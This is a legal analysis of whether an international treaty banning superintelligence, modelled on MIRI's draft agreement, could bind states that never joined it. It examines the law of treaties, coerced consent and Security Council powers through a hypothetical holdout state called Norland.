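# Legal Authority to Impose an AI Prohibition on States That Never Agreed to It

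## The problem and the legal terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies are trying to. A number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to prohibit the attempt through an international treaty. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, however, and some states may refuse. Lawyers call a state that has not consented a non-party, or a "third state". International law only partly settles what the treaty's members could lawfully do about a non-party that kept trying to build superintelligence.

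No prohibition treaty is in force. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), issued by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. The same week, three AI executives briefed the United Nations Security Council, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligence, but these would leave other governments free to decide for themselves. Talks on narrower subjects move slowly too. Negotiators in Geneva had been trying to agree firm rules on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 they settled for two more years of discussion, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*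 (Associated Press, 2026).

### Why one holdout matters

Many treaties do some good even if only some countries join. If most countries stop making a chemical that damages the ozone layer, the layer recovers somewhat even though a few carry on. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think a single non-party could defeat the ban's purpose, because they expect one project anywhere to endanger everyone. That premise is disputed. The ban's supporters say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, but a reader who puts it far lower will see holdouts as an ordinary problem for a treaty.

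The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, has set out the worry about non-party states in most detail. MIRI observes in a post that under partial adoption, cautious countries slow down while reckless ones keep going and take the lead. Even a harmless non-party has to be monitored, which costs money, and the expense falls hardest on small states with little intelligence capacity. Members could secretly move forbidden research to a non-party. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so a few who emigrate to a non-party could make a large difference. Firms restricted by the treaty would face unrestricted competitors, which gives the restricted firms a reason to lobby their own governments against joining.

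Supporters have an answer on motive. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI extinction risk, argues that a government which understood the danger would have no incentive to race and would want to join. This works only if leaders come to share the belief, and the same page accepts that some might not, in which case signatories might need military force. MIRI's other answer seems stronger to us as outsiders to the dispute would judge it: 

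a coalition that controls the supply of AI chips does not need every state to join. American firms, chiefly NVIDIA, design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced of them require. Control of supply does much less about chips that a country already owns, which wear out over years.

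### The MIRI draft

MIRI's researchers have also written the most detailed treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary, as an illustrative draft for governments to negotiate over. Like the earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it proposes a moratorium above a fixed amount of computing.

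Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The central rule, in Articles II and IV, is that no Party may conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but they count operations because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training. The ceiling is low enough that, by their estimate, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

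Article II also contains a presumption that matters for outsiders. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the Parties assume it is aiming for superintelligence, even if it wanted only a better commercial chatbot.

The United States and China would lead as the only initial members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Kommersant (2026), in *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five years of AI safety talks brought no progress"), reported that a project called AI100 holds a similar premise, that rules on AI risk are possible only if those two countries cooperate. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Council agrees, so a state that joins accepts in advance that two other governments may rewrite its obligations. A government could stay out for that reason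 alone, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

Five articles deal with states outside the agreement.

Article I obliges each Party to ban superintelligence at home. It imposes a weaker duty abroad, where a Party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other Parties to prevent development in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary* confirms that members would have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders. Article I also reserves to Parties the right to own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. A non-party with a large data centre is therefore in the wrong under the draft's terms, even before it trains anything.

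Under Article VI, sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties face a "presumption of denial", which is slightly softer than a flat ban because the technical body could still authorise a sale. Sales of other advanced chips also need authorisation. The draft does not forbid non-parties to rent computing time in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the chips, though Scher and colleagues mention such a ban as a possible further step.

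Article X encourages but does not require Parties to help one another detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries, using satellites and other intelligence means. It also calls on "the nation in which the site is present" to admit inspectors within 24 hours. That wording is not limited to Parties, although the surrounding provisions are plainly meant for them.

Article XII goes furthest. It allows any Party to take "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that a state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", is developing superintelligence or is about to. Outside emergencies, the Party should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then use cyber sabotage, seize chips or carry out military strikes on AI hardware. The Parties promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions, but non-parties have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues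 base the article on the right of self-defence, a claim that needs to be examined separately.

Under Article XV, a state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters during that year and remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

Only Parties can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. A non-party could be the target of every measure just described and would have no right under the agreement to challenge any of them.

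Other proposals would put similar pressure on states that do not join. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a coalition that would start without the superpowers and would restrict both chip exports to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. The legal problem would therefore remain even if another text replaced MIRI's.

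### Norland

Suppose that a prohibition treaty following MIRI's model is in force, with the United States and China among its members, and that an invented state, Norland, has not joined. Norland belongs to the United Nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO). It owns 20,000 chips in the class of NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI processor, and plans a training run of 5×10^25 operations, fifty times the treaty's ceiling. The run would be large but not exceptional, since developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, according to the estimate in MIRI's summary.

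The length of the run depends on how fast the chips work. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so we assume Norland gets 40 percent of that speed.

20,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 = 8×10^18 operations per second

5×10^25 operations ÷ 8×10^18 per second = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

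Any legal procedure meant to stop the run before it finishes must do so within 72 days of the start of training. Different assumptions change this figure, usually making it lower.

| Assumptions | Length of run |
|---|---|
| 20,000 chips at 40% of rated speed | 72 days |
| 20,000 chips at 50% | 58 days |
| 25,000 chips at 40% | 58 days |
| 20,000 chips at 50%, with 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 29 days |

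The last row uses the precision and utilisation from one of Scher and colleagues' calculations, settings they describe as realistic but optimistic. Norland would pass the 10^24 ceiling about 35 hours into the 72-day run. A coalition that waited for proof of a breach would have it on the second day and could then only try to stop the run from finishing.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a site with twice that many should be visible before training begins. This might allow early action, but that action would be a response only to a plan, and some legal grounds require more than that.

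Seventy-two days is very short by the standards of ordinary diplomacy. Ten Norland runs could fit, one after another, into the two-year extension of the autonomous weapons talks. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that governments took over ten years to go from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even the MIRI draft gives its own members 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities.

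Norland has also ordered 5,000 more chips through a reseller in another country. If they arrive before training starts, they will shorten the run to the 58 days shown in the table. The reseller's country must refuse the sale by default only if it belongs to the treaty. The chips will travel on a ship registered in a third country that, like Norland, has not joined the treaty. That country, known as the flag state, normally has sole authority over the ship on the high seas.

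### Where international law comes from

The world has no legislature that could outlaw Norland's run. The usual starting point for identifying international law is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, which lists the law the court applies. It lists treaties, custom and general principles of law, with court decisions and scholarly writing as aids to finding the rules. The list omits binding decisions of international organisations because their force comes from the treaties that set up those organisations.

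Consent is plainest with treaties. A state signs and ratifies, or it does not.

Customary law is unwritten. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires or allows it, not merely out of habit or convenience. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Consent plays a smaller role here, since a state that says nothing while a rule forms is usually bound by it. A state that objects openly and consistently during that period, known as a persistent objector, stays exempt. But no state can opt out of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide.

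General principles are ideas common to the world's legal systems, such as good faith or the duty to repair damage one wrongfully caused. Courts use them mostly to fill gaps in the law. Probably no one could derive a ceiling of 10^24 operations from them.

An international organisation's decisions bind a state because the state consented earlier, in general terms, to follow them. When Norland joined the United Nations, it agreed under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can issue binding orders under Chapter VII, and members must obey even orders they oppose. Norland also benefits from its WTO membership, because other members have made trade commitments to it.

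Much of what governments produce together is "soft law", such as declarations, principles and codes of conduct. Soft law may carry political weight, but it creates no legal duty by itself. Baker found in 2024 that most international work on AI was soft law, and so is the 22-country declaration of 2026.

On the usual reading of the *Lotus* case of 1927, the emphasis on consent means that the coalition has to find a rule forbidding Norland's training run, and Norland does not have to find one permitting it. The case was about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, and the ICJ's predecessor held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Lawyers still argue about how far that presumption reaches.

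### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about holdouts tend to treat three questions as one: whether any rule binds Norland to stop, whether other states may lawfully put pressure on it, and whether any court can decide the matter. Answering one often does little to settle the others.

Even if no rule binds Norland, other states may put pressure on it. They may do many unfriendly things that break no legal duty, such as ending aid or refusing visas. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it needs no prior wrong by the target. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, and the law excuses it only as a proportionate answer to the target state's earlier breach. Other states may therefore put more pressure on Norland if it has broken a rule.

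Supporters of a ban can make the opposite mistake by treating a political precedent as a legal one. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as precedent for enforcing a treaty on AI. Scher and colleagues also cite it, but they say their precedents demonstrate that a mechanism can be put into effect, which is precedent in the political sense. The strike is evidence that a government was willing and able to act, but it does not establish that the law allowed the action. Iran had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Norland has never joined the treaty that others would enforce against it.

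The question about courts is also separate, because no international court has automatic authority over all states. The ICJ can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and fewer than half of UN members have accepted it in general terms. In March 1995 Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas, and Spain took Canada to the ICJ. Canada had excluded such disputes from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1994, so in December 1998 the court held that it could not hear the case. It never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful.

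Either side could, like Spain, be left without a court to hear its case. The coalition might find none able to declare Norland in breach, and Norland might find none able to hear a complaint about a sabotaged data centre, though it could take a complaint about trade restrictions to the WTO. Litigation can also be slow. In the *Estai* case, the ICJ took more than three and a half years just to decide whether it had jurisdiction. The ICJ can order interim measures within weeks in an urgent case, but only if it appears at first sight to have jurisdiction.

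## Whether the treaty can bind a state outside it, and how consent is obtained

A prohibition treaty cannot by itself oblige Norland to stop training. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for how states make, interpret and end written agreements, requires a coalition that wants to bind Norland by treaty to get Norland's consent. It also limits how the coalition may obtain that consent.

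### Articles 34 to 38

Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Several clauses of the MIRI draft therefore do not bind Norland. The draft reserves large clusters of AI chips for Parties and calls for the host of a suspect site to admit inspectors within 24 hours. As far as the treaty goes, Norland may keep its chips, turn the inspectors away and exceed the ceiling of 10^24 operations.

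Article 34 prevents the treaty from imposing new duties on Norland, but the treaty can still cause it hardship. Coalition members can promise one another not to sell Norland chips, as long as each was already free to refuse the sale. If a member had promised Norland something in an earlier treaty, that promise still binds it. When the two treaties cover the same subject, Article 30 provides that the one both the member and Norland belong to governs relations between them.

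Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Silence is not enough, and neither is conduct that happens to look like compliance. Norland would not accept the ceiling by keeping its training runs small for five years to save money, or through a speech by its prime minister praising AI safety. A signed note accepting the ceiling would bind it, provided the members had meant to let outsiders accept it that way. The MIRI draft has no clause inviting such notes, though adding one would be easy.

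Rights are easier to acquire. Under Article 36, the parties must still intend to give the right, but the law presumes that the third state assents unless it indicates otherwise. The Treaty of Versailles, for example, opened the Kiel Canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, including those that had not signed. A state that uses such a right must respect the conditions attached to it, which could be useful to the coalition. If the final treaty gave non-parties a right to rent monitored chips in member countries, on condition that they disclosed their own large data centres, Norland would have to disclose its large data centres to rent the chips.

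Norland might also claim rights under the draft's limits on Protective Actions, which forbid annexation and require members to minimise civilian harm. It would have to show that the members meant to give those protections to outsiders. Only Parties can use the draft's dispute procedure, which suggests the members did not.

Once a third state has accepted an obligation under Article 35, Article 37 bars the parties from changing it without that state's consent, unless both sides agreed otherwise. This could make written acceptance more attractive to Norland than membership. Under Article 40 of the Convention, an amendment by default binds only the parties that agree to it, but the MIRI draft overrides that rule by letting its Executive Council amend the treaty for all members. If Washington and Beijing cut the ceiling to 10^23, Norland would have to follow as a member, but could refuse if it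 had accepted the original ceiling from outside the treaty.

Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule becomes customary law and binds outsiders on that basis, which takes separate proof.

The United States, which would lead the coalition, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, and France never signed it. Both are still bound by the rule in Article 34 that a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent, because that rule was customary law before the Convention, and Articles 3 and 4 preserve rules that apply to treaties independently of it. A government that denied the rule would also have trouble explaining why treaties bind anyone, since the usual explanation is that states agreed to them.

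### The Free Zones case

The leading illustration is *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice (PCIJ), the ICJ's predecessor. After the Napoleonic wars, treaties of 1815 and 1816 kept French and Sardinian customs posts back from the border near Geneva so that the city could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. France later acquired Savoy from Sardinia, and by 1919 it wanted to move the posts up to the border and sought to do so through the peace treaty being negotiated at Versailles. Article 435 declared the old arrangements "no longer consistent with present conditions" and left France and Switzerland to agree on new ones.

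Switzerland was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles. France sent it the draft article on 4 May 1919, and the Swiss government replied the next day. It accepted the text, with an express reservation that it was not agreeing to abolish the zones. In 1921 the two governments signed a convention abolishing them, but Swiss voters rejected it in February 1923. France moved its customs line anyway that November.

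The PCIJ found that Article 435 had not abolished the zones, mainly because its wording did not go that far. The judges added that Switzerland had not joined the treaty, so the article could bind it only as far as the Swiss government had agreed. Only the Swiss note of 5 May determined how far that was. France's reply gave its own interpretation but could not enlarge what Switzerland had conceded. The judges reasoned that even if the article had required the two countries to abolish the zones, France could not have enforced that requirement because Switzerland had not accepted it.

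The remarks about third states were not needed to decide the case, because the wording of Article 435 had already settled it. A lawyer for the coalition could raise this point, but it would not help much, because the remarks applied a rule that states already recognised and later wrote into the Vienna Convention. The states behind the Treaty of Versailles included most of the great powers, but their number and strength gave them no authority over Switzerland's rights. The case also shows why Norland should put any partial acceptance in writing and list what the acceptance leaves out.

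### Treaties said to bind everyone

Some lawyers argue that certain treaties create an "objective regime", a status that every state must respect whether or not it joined the treaty. If they are right, a coalition might argue that a ban on superintelligence should bind every state because it protects everyone.

The Åland Islands, in the Baltic, are the classic example. Russia promised Britain and France in 1856 not to fortify them. Finland took over the islands when it became independent of Russia, and in 1920 the League of Nations asked a committee of jurists about their status. The jurists concluded that the promise had created a settlement in the general European interest, that Finland had to respect it, and that Sweden could insist on it despite never having been a party. The case helps the coalition less than it seems to, because Russia had agreed to the restriction while it owned the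 islands, and Finland inherited them with the restriction attached. Norland has never agreed to anything, and neither has any previous owner of its territory. The precedent would be closer if Norland had broken away from a member state.

Antarctica is a more recent candidate. Twelve states made the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and its members undertake to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, so that "no one" acts there against its principles. That duty falls on the members. Malaysia criticised the arrangement at the United Nations for years before joining in 2011. Most states have tolerated the treaty, but Antarctica has no sovereign whom everyone recognises, whereas Norland's data centre is on Norland's own land.

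The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts, prepared the text of the Vienna Convention. Humphrey Waldock, who was in charge of the draft, proposed an article on objective regimes in 1964. It covered treaties about a particular territory, waterway or area of sea or airspace, and required the consent of any state with authority over the place concerned. Other states would be treated as accepting the regime if they did not protest within a set number of years. The Commission dropped the proposal because it considered that the articles on rights for third states and on custom went as far as the law then allowed. Even Waldock's article would not have bound Norland, because Norland controls the territory and has withheld its consent.

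The ICJ came closer to the coalition's position in its 1949 opinion on *Reparation for Injuries*. Members of an extremist group killed the UN mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem in 1948, before Israel joined the United Nations. The General Assembly asked whether the organisation could bring a claim against a state outside it. The court answered that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create an organisation whose legal existence did not depend on recognition by states outside it.

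If nearly every state joined the AI treaty, its technical body might gain the same standing and could then claim compensation if Norland's agents injured one of its inspectors abroad. But being able to bring a claim does not include the power to legislate, and the court never suggested that UN membership rules bound Israel before Israel joined. A coalition of a few dozen states would have trouble relying on the opinion, because the United Nations now has 193 members.

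Article 2(6) of the UN Charter directs the United Nations to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. Hans Kelsen, an influential legal theorist, thought it placed duties on non-members, but most lawyers read it as an instruction to the organisation. The dispute does not matter here, because Norland already belongs to the United Nations and the Charter's principles contain no limit on training AI. An AI treaty that copied Article 2(6) could likewise require its members to try to make outsiders comply, but it could not give them any new legal power to do so.

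### Signing without ratifying

If Norland's foreign minister signed the treaty subject to ratification by parliament, and parliament never voted, the treaty's rules would not bind Norland. The Permanent Court of International Justice reached that result for a treaty on navigable waterways in *Territorial Jurisdiction of the International Commission of the River Oder* (1929). Other governments argued that Poland had to follow the waterways treaty because Poland had ratified an earlier treaty that referred to a future agreement of that kind. The court held that the waterways treaty could not bind Poland unless Poland ratified it, although Poland lost the case on other grounds.

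Signing the treaty does oblige a state, under Article 18, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. An ordinary breach would not be enough to violate this obligation. Norland probably would not violate it by failing to register its chips, because it could still register them after ratifying.

The planned run of 5×10^25 operations is a harder case. The coalition would argue that a superintelligence, once built, could make later compliance pointless, so a signatory must not take steps towards one. Norland would reply that its run was not exceptional by industry standards and that one more large model would leave the treaty's purpose intact. The coalition could not rely on the draft's presumption that such a run aims at superintelligence, because a signatory has not yet agreed to that presumption. Norland seems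 to have the stronger argument unless there is evidence that this run is unusually dangerous.

In any event, Norland could end the duty by sending a letter saying that it did not intend to join the treaty, even the day before training began. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000 and told the UN Secretary-General in May 2002 that it did not intend to join.

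### Leaving the treaty

A state that ratifies takes on all the treaty's duties, but it may leave if the treaty allows withdrawal. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases it from further performance once the withdrawal takes effect. It remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, and under Article 43 it is still bound by any duty that exists independently of the treaty.

North Korea tested these rules when it moved to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had joined in 1985. The treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and would be out the next day. Many governments thought it had to begin a new three-month period,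 and some questioned whether a state already in breach could leave at all. The treaty's members avoided deciding North Korea's status at later conferences. Even if a new three-month period was required, it had ended by April 2003, more than three years before North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

Scher and colleagues cite this history in support of Article XV of the MIRI draft, which claims authority over states that have left the treaty. Their precedent is Resolution 1718, in which the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. The resolution bound North Korea because it was a member of the United Nations, and the Council could have adopted it against a state that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution is therefore good precedent for going to the Council, but it provides little evidence of what a treaty can do to former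 members on its own.

Parts of Article XV can still bind a departing state. It remains a member during the twelve months' notice, so it still has a duty to remove or disable its chips. If it kept the chips until the year ended, it would leave with that duty unperformed, and the other members could plausibly keep demanding that it comply. Article 70 also lets a treaty create duties that continue after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a member leaves, and investors could still bring claims against Italy after it left in 2016.

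A similar clause could keep the ceiling in force for former members for a fixed period, but the MIRI draft has none. It treats a former member as a non-Party and applies Article XII to it, as it would to Norland. This gives members no authority beyond whatever they have over any outsider, and their claim to use force would still depend on self-defence. A better-drafted clause could record advance consent to inspections or to the seizure of chips. Advance consent to military strikes is much more doubtful, because the ban on aggressive force is a peremptory norm and Article 53 voids a treaty that conflicts with such a norm.

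Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons. They suggest physical safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chip clusters, or hardware that stops working unless several countries renew its licence. These would still work if a departing government denied having any obligations. But strict exit terms may also deter states from joining. Norland would have to give up its 20,000 chips if it joined and then left, but it can keep them if it never joins.

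### Why a state might agree

The coalition's best prospect of obtaining consent is to make membership attractive. Under the MIRI draft, members may keep running existing AI systems under supervision. Norland might be able to keep its data centre, because large sites can be converted into monitored facilities that remain their owners' property. Scher and colleagues also propose security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions for states that these benefits don't persuade. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other countries.

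The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for the idea that benefits can attract wide membership, since it combines a ban with access to peaceful nuclear technology and has 191 parties by one count. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside and built nuclear weapons, which shows that benefits can fail to attract the few governments that most want what a treaty forbids.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that informed governments would need little inducement to join. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, the paper argues, racing defeats its own purpose. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The winner might lose control of a system able to overpower armies, and even a controlled system could give a handful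 of people enough power to end democracy at home.

They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each gains by racing whatever the other does. Their printed table of payoffs does not quite match this description. It gives 2 points to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races against it, which would make restraint the best choice even against a racing rival. The two figures seem to have been swapped. With that corrected, the payoffs to one state are:

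| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one ninth (about 11 percent). This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the rival would hold back.

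From this they infer that a treaty would need little enforcement. The inference is reasonable for two governments that both fear superintelligence and distrust each other, but much weaker for a holdout. Suppose Norland thinks it could control the technology and values winning alone at 12 points. Racing is then worth 1 + 11*p*, which exceeds 10*p* at every value of *p*, so reassurance about other countries would not change its choice. Norland may also think its run will produce only an ordinary commercial model. The inference does not apply to a government with that belief, yet the ceiling of 10^24 would stop its project too.

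Katzke and Futerman add that the fear of war "may be enforcement enough". That fear can also lead a state to sign a treaty, but a signature obtained this way is not always valid under the law of treaties.

### Consent under threat

Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. At the Vienna conference, nineteen states, most of them developing countries, proposed counting economic and political pressure as force. Western governments objected that almost any hard bargain might then be open to challenge, and the sponsors did not press their amendment to a vote. Governments thus chose to leave economic pressure out of Article 52, and the conference instead adopted a separate, non-binding declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties.

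In 1973, before the Convention took effect, the ICJ treated the rule on force as existing law in a fisheries dispute between the United Kingdom and Iceland. It also set a demanding standard of proof, refusing to act on Iceland's vague, unsupported suggestion that it had made an earlier agreement under British naval pressure.

A state that proves it was coerced by force into a treaty cannot keep some provisions and discard the rest, because Article 44 forbids separation in such cases. It can still contest the treaty after complying for years, since the rule on acquiescence in Article 45 does not extend to coercion under Article 52. If the treaty has many parties, only the coerced state's consent is invalid, and the others remain bound to one another.

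This creates a difficulty for the MIRI draft, whose commentary lists members' ability to make and hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. Those responses include military strikes. If the strikes would be unlawful, one of the advertised benefits of membership is relief from an unlawful threat. A state that joined after an explicit warning under Article XII could later argue that its membership was void. The argument would be harder to make for a state that had read the article and worried about it but received no warning.

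For the approaches that the coalition might make to Norland, the results are as follows.

| What the coalition does | Whether Norland's consent is valid |
|---|---|
| Offers chips, computing time or money to the state | Yes |
| Bribes Norland's negotiator | Norland may cancel it (Article 50) |
| Threatens the negotiator personally | No (Article 51) |
| Threatens sanctions or an end to aid | Yes, as far as Article 52 is concerned |
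| Threatens an airstrike that the Charter forbids | No (Article 52) |
| Threatens force that the Security Council has authorised | Yes |
| Threatens to sabotage the data centre by computer | Unsettled, because lawyers disagree about when sabotage amounts to force |

Suppose the coalition offers to release the 5,000 chips Norland has ordered and to supply computing time for its hospitals and universities if Norland cancels the run and accepts inspectors. If Norland accepts, the agreement binds it, even if its government resents the terms. Norland's consent would still be valid if the coalition also threatened to end all chip sales and development aid should it refuse. Some of those measures might breach trade commitments, and Norland could complain about them separately, but it could not use Article 52 to escape the treaty. If an admiral from a member state instead warns that missiles will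 hit the data centre on day 30 of the run, and Norland signs the next morning, it can probably disown the treaty, unless the strike would have been lawful.

A lawful offer also has to work quickly. Full ratification could easily take longer than the 72-day run, and Norland's voters or parliament might refuse, as the Swiss did in 1923. But a foreign minister can normally commit a state in writing without special authority, and Article 25 allows a treaty to apply provisionally before it is in force. The coalition could ask Norland for a short signed note accepting the ceiling while negotiations continue. Such a reply can come quickly, as when Switzerland answered France's draft in a day.

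## What the Security Council can order every state to do

Norland never joined the prohibition treaty, but as a member of the United Nations it would have a legal duty to stop the training run if the Security Council ordered it to. Such an order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

### How the Charter makes an order binding

Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. Norland therefore consented in advance to decisions it could not foresee.

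Article 39 requires the Council to make a finding before it uses Chapter VII. In Norland's case, that would be a finding of a threat to the peace. The article does not require that anyone has broken the law, which matters because Norland's run breaches no treaty it has joined.

After that finding, the Council can choose among three kinds of measure. Article 40 covers provisional steps, such as a suspension, that leave each side's legal claims intact. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport or communications, so an order under it would not authorise anyone to bomb a data centre. Article 42 covers force, if the Council considers that the milder measures would fail or have failed. The Charter provides for governments to put troops at the Council's disposal by agreement, but none has ever made such an agreement, so the Council authorises willing states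 to use force instead.

Article 48 lets the Council place duties on all members or only some, so it could address an order to the few countries that make advanced chips. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement, so a Council embargo would override a trade commitment to Norland. It would also bind the country where Norland's chip reseller operates and the flag state of the ship, even if neither had joined the AI treaty.

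Chapter VII enforcement measures can apply even if Norland objects that what it does with its own computers is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) keeps the United Nations out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts these measures. Norland could also try to leave the organisation. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, though Indonesia announced its departure in January 1965 and returned in September 1966. Leaving might free Norland from Article 25, but its suppliers would still have to obey the embargo.

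### Which words create a duty

Much of what the Council adopts is only a recommendation. The leading guidance on telling recommendations from binding decisions comes from the ICJ (1971) advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had continued to govern Namibia after the United Nations ended its mandate there. In resolution 276 (1970), the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon other states to avoid dealings inconsistent with that declaration.

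The judges advised examining a resolution's wording, the debates that led to it, the Charter articles it cites and any other relevant circumstances. They did not confine Article 25 to Chapter VII. They also held that a decision binds members that voted against it and members not on the Council, because otherwise the Council would lose its essential powers. They found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw, and by 11 to 4 that other UN members had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal and not support it.

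Diplomats usually write "decides that" a state "shall" do something when they want to bind it, and "calls upon" or "urges" when they do not. This convention is not a strict test. In the Namibia opinion, the court found that resolution 276 imposed a duty even though it used "calls upon". The effect of "demands" is less clear. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza without citing Chapter VII. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) reports that the United States described the resolution as non-binding, while China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen said it was binding.

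Article 40 raises a similar difficulty because it has the Council "call upon" the parties to comply. The textbook *The UN Security Council and International Law* treats Article 40 measures as potentially binding. It cites the Council's 1948 order under Article 40 for a ceasefire in Palestine, which gave the forces in Jerusalem 24 hours to stop fighting. A coalition with only 72 days should avoid the argument by writing "decides" in its resolution.

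### Whether building an AI can threaten the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to much more than armies massing at a border. In 1977 it found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was itself such a threat. It imposed an embargo and ordered all states to stop helping South Africa, then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, develop nuclear weapons. That finding is useful to the coalition because it concerned a capability that a state was acquiring, although the Council also relied on South Africa's violence at home and attacks on its neighbours.

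In January 1992 the Council's members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could threaten peace. They also described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat in itself, and committed to preventing the spread of the technology to make them. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no government had caused it. It was more hesitant over COVID-19. It adopted its first resolution on the disease in July 2020, 112 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and found only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace.

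Judges have given the Council wide but not unlimited discretion over such findings. The most detailed ruling is *Tadić* (1995), from the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, argued that the Council had no power to create the court trying him. The judges described a threat to the peace as more a political concept than a legal one, but held that the Council must at least respect the Charter's purposes and principles. Based on UN members' practice, they concluded that a civil war could be such a threat. They also held that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could set up a criminal court though the article doesn't mention one. The chamber was judging the legality of its own creation, and its reasoning does not bind other courts, but lawyers rely on it heavily.

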